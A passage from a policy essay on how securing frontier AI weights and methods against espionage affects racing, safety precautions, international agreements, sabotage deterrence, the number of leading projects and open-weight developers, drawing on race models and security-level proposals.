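The comparison between the last two columns matters more for espionage. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones mostly do not. The stronger team wins, so the danger is high only when both are weak. If everyone knows everything, even a very capable leader cuts corners when the follower is close behind. The extra knowledge therefore increases the danger when the limit is 2 and the enmity is 1. It reduces the danger when the limit is 1 and the enmity is 0.5, because a lead of 0.5 is then enough for complete safety and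 the leader often learns that it has such a lead.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a higher score only makes victory more likely. A number called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20.

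When luck also affects who wins, rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities can make the race safer. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, it does so when decisiveness is below about 6, because cutting corners then only slightly improves the chance of winning. Above that, it makes the race more dangerous.

They offer the missile race of the late 1950s as a case where better knowledge would have helped. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, by contrast, learning of a rival's progress intensified the competition. The United States had given its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik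 in October 1957, and it launched its own satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since a historian could probably find others that fit less well.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If so, a laboratory that hides its progress makes the race more dangerous at first and safer later. Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, so it is hard to say which stage the race has reached.

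They also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance by testing its own version. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own care. Someone who steals model weights becomes this kind of loser, because they can run a powerful model but may have little idea how to run it safely.

### Moving capability and revealing it

A spy can help a rival by copying weights or methods, which advances the rival's capability, or by reporting what the leader has built, which reveals the leader's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues model very effective espionage as both sides knowing everything, but they keep each state's capability fixed, so their spies reveal capabilities without stealing anything. Security stops both copying and reporting, and the two effects can work against each other.

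The 2013 model indicates how large these effects could be. If rivals know everything about each other, theft that halves every lead raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent, given a limit of 2 and an enmity of 1. If the leader prevented theft but let its rival see its progress, the chance would return to 42 per cent. If both sides also hid their progress, it would fall to 33 per cent. With a limit of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, preventing theft again lowers the chance from 67 to 42 per cent, but hiding progress then raises it to 56 per cent.

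The safest policy between moderately hostile rivals would therefore be to guard weights and methods but publish what the models can do, roughly as Kokotajlo proposes. In a decisive race between bitter rivals, it might be safer to hide what the models can do as well.

The leader's beliefs also matter, because it chooses its precautions based on the lead it thinks it has. Suppose the leader is again 0.6 ahead at an enmity of 1, and the follower can see the leader's precautions and respond to them.

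| Has the follower stolen enough to cut the lead to 0.2? | Does the leader think so? | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| Yes | No | 0.6 | Follower, with a safety just below 0.4 | About 60% |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |

A false alarm is as dangerous as a theft the leader has discovered, and more dangerous than one it has missed. Security therefore makes a leader more careful only if the leader trusts it. Mild suspicion would do no harm in this example. A leader that thinks theft has a probability of *p* can expect 0.6 × (1 − *p*) if it keeps its safety at 0.6, and 0.2 if it cuts it to 0.2, so it should keep 0.6 unless *p* is above two-thirds. But a chief executive who was as sure as Coxon that spies were inside, and who assumed they had taken everything, would cut safety even if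 they had taken nothing.

Better intelligence can also prevent a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

### Who invests when research leaks

Both models give each team its capability at the start. In reality, developers decide how much to spend, and the prospect of theft affects that decision.

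A follower that can steal from the leader has less reason to do its own research, as Glitz and Meyersson found in East Germany. It also has less reason to hurry, since it will get much of what the leader discovers anyway. If better security stops the theft, the follower must either fall behind or build its own research programme. A large state that believes AI will determine military power is likely to build one, so better security could add a second serious competitor to the race, though probably a slower one.

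A leading laboratory that expects theft has less to gain from research. Suppose, for illustration, that a training programme costs $10 billion and would earn $14 billion if nobody stole the results, but only $6 billion if somebody did. If the chance of theft is 60 per cent, the programme earns $9.2 billion on average and is not worth starting. If security cuts the chance to 20 per cent, it earns $12.4 billion on average and is worth starting. Patents and trade-secret law use the same reasoning to encourage research. People who want AI to advance more slowly therefore cannot assume that better security will help them.

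*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the risk of theft is a reason not to race. Rivals could take away a substantial part of a leader's advantage with operations less ambitious than stealing the weights, so a leader should expect to gain less from winning. If that is right, a country that solved its security problem would find racing more attractive.

Fear of theft could also make a leading company hurry. If it expects a rival to have its new model within six months, it has a reason to sell the model widely, or use it for research, before then. In the AI 2027 scenario, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes it, a leak of weights sets off a sprint to copy and scale up the system. It is hard to say whether this effect would outweigh the weaker incentive to invest. A company that has already paid for its data centres would probably hurry, while one still deciding whether to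 build them might hold back.

### What a secure leader does with its lead

In the 2013 model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because the lead has no other use. A real leader could also use its lead to earn more money, get further ahead or dominate its rivals.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give the leader more choice. Two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances independently at a steady pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that can rise as the gap widens. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader advances a certain distance beyond safety research and then pauses. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable. Whether the firms race therefore depends heavily on how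 dangerous they believe the technology is, however secure the lead.

A secure lead can still determine how long a pause lasts. If the leader pauses three months of full-speed development beyond what safety research can handle, and safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm, it needs six months to catch up. A follower nine months behind does not draw level until after that work is finished. If theft has cut the lead to two months, the follower draws level after two months, when safety research still has four months of work to do. The pause then continues only if both firms hold back, which they may do in the model, provided they are not too far beyond safety research.

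But Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are less likely to hold back when they can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can get further ahead before its rival responds. So security may lengthen a pause by keeping the follower behind, but it may also undermine the pause by hiding the leader's progress from the follower.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies another model, in which a firm that stops can never restart, and examines how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If firms learn this too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, even though each would rather stop if the other did. Learning faster usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Espionage that reliably revealed when a rival had stopped might benefit both firms.

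The follower's behaviour may matter as much as the leader's. Emery-Xu and colleagues report an earlier model in which a larger gap makes a race more dangerous between bitter rivals but less dangerous between milder ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which studies when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a moderately hostile follower waits until it has caught up, so theft could lead that follower to take the risk sooner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which players' positions in an AI race affected how many risks they took, and the results suggest that fear of falling behind encourages unsafe choices. These results come from exploratory analyses of a game, so they are weak evidence about governments. Still, they are a reason to doubt the 2013 model's assumption that only the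 winner's precautions matter, and to worry about how a follower might behave if security keeps it far behind.

Statements by company leaders are slightly encouraging. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither said he would pause merely because his company was safely ahead.

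None of these models lets a follower choose whether to steal, or a leader choose how much to spend on stopping it. Emery-Xu and colleagues list spying and the choice of how much to invest as subjects for future work. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm advances only by its own efforts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) holds the share of effort that goes into research fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) comes closer, because its follower makes some of its progress through diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas by any route. A fuller model would have to include thefts that the leader may not notice, distinguish stolen AI models from stolen methods, and let both sides change their budgets. Until somebody builds one, the claim that secure leaders take more care rests on combining results from models that each leave out part of the problem.

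### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a secure lead may be neither possible nor desirable. A state close to building an AI far better than people at almost everything threatens its rivals, because it might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. The rivals will not wait to see which happens, and they can sabotage the project fairly easily because large data centres are easy to see and hard to defend. A state that understands this will not openly bid for dominance. The paper calls the resulting stalemate mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

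They describe a ladder of possible actions:

1. spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often, along with theft of the weights
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities

The arrangement depends on espionage, because a state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies takes only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone.

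They want strong security against terrorists and against insiders who would publish weights out of conviction, because nobody can recall a model once it is public. But they consider security against a superpower implausible. It would take years of extreme effort and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. It would also make conflict more likely, since a state that hides and fortifies its project looks as if it is preparing to dominate. They compare this to missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. On RAND's scale, they would accept something like SL3 and regard SL5 as a provocation, whereas Nevo and the SL5 Task Force want almost the opposite.

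Several critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons, including the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is for states to see one another's progress. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a state that relies on sabotage has to judge which training run would go too far. If it overlooks that run, the deterrent fails, and if it attacks an ordinary one, it may start a needless conflict.

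Covert sabotage has a further weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives a saboteur cover, but a developer that blames a bug for a ruined run has not been deterred.

They also put theft of weights at the same level as sabotage, but sabotage sets the leader back, while theft brings the thief level with the leader and leaves the leader's project intact. The 2013 model implies that both sides cut the most corners when they are level. Spying that only reveals a project would support the stalemate better than spying that also copies it, but an agency that can observe a project can often copy it too.

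Katzke and Futerman (2024) described a similar problem a few months earlier in *The Manhattan Trap*, but drew a different conclusion. If spies can get into an American project to build superintelligence, rivals will keep pace and America will gain little from racing. If security keeps the spies out, rivals may attack the project. Extreme security may even make an attack easier, because it concentrates the project in a few places. They conclude that both sides would do better to agree not to build such a system. They think each side would keep the agreement as long as it believed the other was doing so, because a race would endanger both.

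Whether strong security would provoke rivals to attack a project depends on how threatening they find it. A company that is nine months ahead in chatbots and coding assistants is unlikely to provoke an air strike, however well it guards its weights. A company might provoke one if it announced that it was about to automate all its research inside an SL5 facility.

### Agreements that depend on secure weights

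Suppose two states agree not to train models above a certain size. Inspectors can enforce this by finding the chips and checking what they are used for, since a large training run takes many thousands of them. But running a single copy of a 2-terabyte model takes only about a dozen chips. A state that stole the other's best model would gain what it had promised not to develop, and could run it in a building that inspectors would have no reason to visit.

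*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats secure weights as part of how an agreement would be verified. To check how a state uses a model, inspectors have to watch every running copy. A promising way to do this is to keep the weights inside one data centre and watch it closely. Scher and Thiergart also suggest capping the traffic in and out of small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. The cap would let through written answers but not the constant exchange of data needed to train one model across many groups. It would also slow down a thief trying to copy the weights.

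Theft also changes the temptation to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on chips that could enforce agreed rules, sets out a simple model of the decision. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Breaking it starts a race that may end in catastrophe, worth 0, or in victory, worth more than 1. Suppose that victory is worth 2, defeat is worth nothing and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. Breaking the agreement is then worth:

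0.8 × 2 × (chance that the first to cheat wins)

If inspectors catch cheats quickly, that chance is close to 50 per cent and cheating is worth only 0.8. Stealing the rival's best model first might raise the chance to 70 per cent and the value of cheating to 1.12. Fast inspection and secure weights both help keep that value below 1.

Inspection and security can conflict, however. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to threaten a state's security. An inspector who can confirm that a laboratory has stopped training may also learn how it trains. Confidential computing could ease this conflict by letting both sides run an agreed test on a model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing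 chips may not withstand a determined state, and the later attacks on Intel and AMD processors support this warning.

A leader that keeps its discoveries secret can also use them in a negotiation. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a bargain works only when the gap between them is of certain sizes, and a leader whose discoveries have already leaked has little to offer.

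A follower's dependence on the leader can also help an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a lead gives the leader time to respond to a breach, because the follower first has to close the gap. A follower that relies little on diffusion closes it faster. If strong security had forced the follower to build up its own research years earlier, the leader might have less time to respond than if the follower had kept copying. For an agreement, the best time to secure the most dangerous models would therefore be just before it starts, which again favours preparing SL5 in advance and switching it on late.

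A country with a secure enough lead might not need an agreement for a while. Scher and Thiergart note that if chip export controls and very strong protection of weights kept the United States ahead, it could regulate frontier AI at home without worrying that someone else would build it first. That would suit the United States better than its rivals, which would have no say in the rules and, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, strong reason to consider sabotage.

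## The number and kind of leading projects

Security can change who competes at the frontier as well as how hard they race. Much of its cost is the same for a small developer as for a large one, and reaching the highest levels of security requires help that only a government can give. Strict security could therefore leave fewer leading projects and tie those that remain more closely to the state.

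### Costs that do not shrink with the company

There are few public figures for the cost of strong security. The clearest is Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres. But this seems to cover whole facilities, and any large AI data centre costs billions, so it does not show how much the security adds. Nobody seems to have published a cost for SL3 or SL4.

The SL5 draft shows why security would cost small developers proportionally more. Thiergart and colleagues require two cleared people in the secure rooms at all times, which takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees, however many servers the rooms hold. If staff leave secret material in the open, guards must be able to respond to an alarm within five minutes. The developer also has to persuade chipmakers to add security features before they finalise a design. A company that buys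 hundreds of thousands of chips might manage that, but a start-up probably could not.

Suppose, for illustration, that strict security costs every developer $2 billion a year plus 3 per cent of its budget.

| Developer's annual budget | Cost of security | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $3.5 billion | 7% |
| $10 billion | $2.3 billion | 23% |
| $4 billion | $2.1 billion | 53% |

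Higher costs also reduce the number of developers the market can support. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its authors call rough, points out that two projects can share a market if its revenue is more than double the cost of one. By the same reasoning, a market worth $200 billion a year can support four projects that cost $45 billion each. If security adds $10 billion to the cost of each project, the market can support only three.

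Delays may cost as much as guards and walls. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over the centre's life. At the same rate, a six-month delay to a one-gigawatt site would cost more than $2.5 billion. Newcomers have one advantage here, because building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, as IAPS notes.

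The price of computing power already keeps almost every company away from the frontier, so the added cost of security would mainly exclude developers that can afford a very large training run but not a secure site too. They could rent space from a cloud company that spreads the cost over many customers. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build their own models, so these developers would depend on a competitor, and they would still have to vet their own staff and compartmentalise their own research.

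The cost of security keeps developers out of the frontier only if a law or a customer, such as an army, requires them to pay it. Otherwise, a small developer can skip the expense and spend the money on research. A law that applied only to the most capable models would spare developers behind the frontier until they caught up, when they would have to pay the full cost.

### What only a government can supply

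Companies can only partly imitate government vetting. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, repeats checks every 13 to 18 months and uses a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. But private employers may consult only the records that the law lets them see. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Nevo also proposes quarterly test attacks led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy.

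The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked partnerships between government and companies sixth among priorities for AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage first. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to laboratories and governments, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring the company business.

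Aschenbrenner offers a partial counter-example in *Situational Awareness*. People at quantitative trading firms told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. He concludes that private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage. That may be optimistic, because a foreign intelligence service has much less use for a trading strategy than for an AI model.

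A government can also help AI companies improve security without taking them over. One way is to set standards, which companies can follow while remaining separate. NIST's draft on data centres follows a call in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for new technical standards for high-security data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Boeing and Lockheed Martin both guard military secrets while competing for contracts. Even the American nuclear weapons programme has had two rival design laboratories since 1952, when Livermore opened to compete with Los Alamos.

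### Three possible arrangements

In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines the leading laboratories joining more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture modelled on defence contracting, rather than the state seizing them. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He thinks security alone makes such a project necessary, and that the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories could well trigger it.

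*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls it almost certain that China has penetrated every American frontier laboratory. It also cites a congressional commission on China that recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. He considers a purely state-run project very unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions and taking them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several paying allies, though he admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

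| | Several secured companies | One merged or government-led project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | One set of sites and staff per company | Fewest, unless the project grows very large | One main site, plus any partner country that holds a copy |
| Size of the prize | One company's model and methods | The best model and everyone's methods | The same, with allied research added |
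| Duplication of defences | High, unless the government shares tools and standards | Low | Low for training, higher if partners host the model |
| Concentration of power | Lowest | Highest | High, but allies can object or leave |

Belfield ranks a national project first for security, an allied one second and private companies last. For feasibility, he ranks private companies first, a national project second and an allied one last. These rankings are his own judgement, and he presents them as a contribution to the debate rather than an attempt to settle it.

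The number of targets matters most for weights, because a thief needs only one good model. Suppose that four companies have equally capable models and that each has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses them is 59 per cent. If all four share a supplier and a single flaw in its product accounts for the whole risk, the chance is 20 per cent. A merged project with a 30 per cent chance of theft would therefore be much safer than four companies with independent risks, but less safe than four exposed to the same flaw.

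Methods are different because each company knows things that the others do not. If each of the four held a quarter of the secret methods and had a 20 per cent chance of losing its share, thieves would get 20 per cent of the methods on average. If the merged project let its researchers share everything, a 30 per cent chance of theft would mean an average loss of 30 per cent. Separate companies act as compartments, and a merged project could set up its own, but it would then lose some of the benefit of bringing the researchers together.

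Forethought expects a merged project to have better defences but to provoke earlier and more serious attacks, especially from China. Its security would therefore improve most against weaker thieves, such as terrorists and small states, who could not respond by trying harder. China's chance of stealing a dangerous model might hardly change. A project much larger than the companies it replaced could even be easier to infiltrate, because it would have more people and buildings.

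Four SL5 sites would cost far more than one, which favours a single project. But the government could pay once to develop secure chips, vetting procedures and tested software, and let every company use them. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, though its researchers say they are not security experts.

Forethought's tentative best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No rival experts could check whether someone had secretly trained its AI to serve one person or faction. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to others. Its founders could write in safeguards, but a government could repeal them more easily than it could create a new competitor.

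Aschenbrenner fears private power more. He thinks a chief executive with a superintelligent system might be able to overthrow the American government, and he trusts the courts, laws and military traditions that already restrain the use of nuclear weapons. He compares a government project with companies that nobody controls, whereas Forethought compares it with companies that the government regulates and helps to protect. Their disagreement depends more on whether the government can regulate and protect companies well than on physical or technical security measures.

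Forethought also suggests ways to stop one company from dominating. For example, the leader could be required to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the recent growth of about 15-fold a year, such a model would be roughly ten months behind. Freely available models are probably less far behind, so at present the sale would create little risk of theft but also help competitors little. The sale would matter more if the leader pulled far ahead.

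An alliance spreads control a little. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and consult its partners, which could withdraw money, researchers or chip-making equipment if they objected. A secret attack on another country would be harder to plan, because the Americans would have to persuade allies and companies to take part. If the United States excluded its allies, they might start a rival project, giving spies another target.

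A Forethought note goes further and drafts a treaty for an international AGI project, which its author tentatively considers feasible and desirable. The author says the draft is almost certainly wrong in its details.

### Hiring from abroad

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all employ many foreign nationals, and several Trump administration officials have called Chinese employees of technology companies a security risk (Mint). At many secret government sites, staff must be citizens, sometimes native-born, and have no close relatives in hostile countries who could be threatened. Belfield expects rules like these to hurt recruitment badly.

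He also notes that American law generally stops a private company from rejecting non-citizens unless the government requires it, so a company that wanted such a ban would need the state's help. Nevo suggests changing employment law to allow stricter screening, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. The SL5 draft relies instead on staff reporting foreign contacts and giving notice of travel, and on closer monitoring as a person's access increases.

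A nationality ban would exclude many honest people and miss some spies. Dean's workshop implies that about one in 280 researchers is a spy or is being coerced. At that rate, a company with 1,000 researchers has a 97 per cent chance of employing at least one. Suppose that 38 per cent of the researchers come from China, MacroPolo's figure for top researchers in the United States, and that they account for three-quarters of the risk. Excluding all of them would cut the chance to 59 per cent. In a core team of 200, it would fall from 51 to about 16 per cent. The ban does more for a small team with access to the most important secrets than for a whole company, but even there, a foreign intelligence service could recruit someone of another nationality.

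Nobody seems to have measured what a frontier laboratory would lose from such a ban. If research slowed by only half a per cent for every 1 per cent of researchers lost, losing 38 per cent of them would slow it by 19 per cent. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of theft from 60 to 20 per cent was worth a slowdown of at most 12 per cent over two years. A company-wide ban that slowed research by 19 per cent would therefore not be worthwhile, even if it reduced the chance of theft by that much.

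The United States has driven talent to a rival before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development. One case does not show how often this happens, but it shows that a country can lose knowledge by expelling people, as well as through misplaced trust.

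Citizenship also failed to keep spies out of the Manhattan Project. Fuchs was a German-born British citizen, but Belfield points out that several of the other atomic spies were Americans. An allied project would have to rely on its partners' vetting, as the Americans did with Fuchs, though it could also hire cleared researchers from several countries.

### Where the weights can be

Power shortages and slow permitting are pushing data centres abroad. IAPS expects many to be built outside the West, where it thinks they will be especially vulnerable. Confidential computing protects against one danger there, a dishonest operator.

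The host country's government is harder to defend against because it can send people into the building, where they could attack the chips directly. Protecting the weights from the host state therefore depends on the guards. A developer would need to trust that government or keep its own people at the site.

SL5 confines each enclave holding model weights to one facility, which tends to favour a small number of domestic sites. Belfield would put the main computing clusters in the United States under the protection of its security agencies. He mentions spreading them across countries, but warns that this would weaken security and slow training. In one experiment, training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

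Partners could use Belfield's finished model over the internet, or receive its weights through licensed companies or agencies in their own countries. Local copies would respond faster and make partners less dependent on Washington, but each would need protection. If each of eight partners had an independent 5 per cent chance of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 34 per cent.

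RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings designed only to run trained models, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Such buildings might eventually let an ally host a sensitive model more safely, if the ally accepted the cost and the inspections.

A sensible rule would let developers keep weights in more places as the weights lose value. A developer could keep its newest internal model at one or two isolated sites, run its commercial models in trusted countries using confidential computing, and worry much less about a model that free ones have overtaken. The rule would need exceptions for older models with dangerous skills, since a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after better models appear.

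### Developers that give their weights away

Developers that publish their models' weights don't need to protect those weights from theft. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people who want to work on the problem, notes that most known frontier models from China are open-weight. Open-weight developers still need to protect unreleased models, customer records and any methods they keep secret. They also have to stop saboteurs from tampering with training, since a hidden flaw would spread to everyone who downloads the model. But they avoid much of the expense of SL4 and SL5.

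Mandatory security would affect open and closed developers very differently. A developer cannot publish a model's weights and also keep them at SL3, so a law requiring SL3 for the most capable models would in effect ban their open release. Developers in other countries could continue to publish.

If open-weight developers rely heavily on leaked methods and distillation, leading labs with strong security could widen their lead. If open-weight developers do well without them, the leading labs will have to recover the cost of security from customers who can get something nearly as good for the price of running it. An extra 7 per cent on costs would matter little to a lab whose product was clearly better, but could matter a lot if the products were almost equal.

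A company that kept its newest model on an isolated SL5 network would sell an older one. Its real lead might grow even as the older model lost customers to free competitors. Comparing only public models would then understate that lead.

| What to watch after leaders tighten security | If leaders are pulling away | If open models are undercutting them |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an open model matches a new skill on unseen tests | It grows | It stays the same or shrinks |
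| Extra price customers pay for the best closed models | It holds or rises | It falls |
| Leaders' internal models, as seen by outside evaluators | They get further ahead of open models | They stay close to open models |
| Number of closed developers at the frontier | It may fall because security is expensive | It falls because customers leave |

The timing could help separate the causes. If open models fall behind after leaders secure their methods but before they do more to stop distillation, leaks were probably helping the followers. If they fall behind only after leaders close the fraudulent accounts, distillation probably mattered more. A chip shortage could cause the same delay, so this comparison is most useful when followers' access to computing has not changed much.
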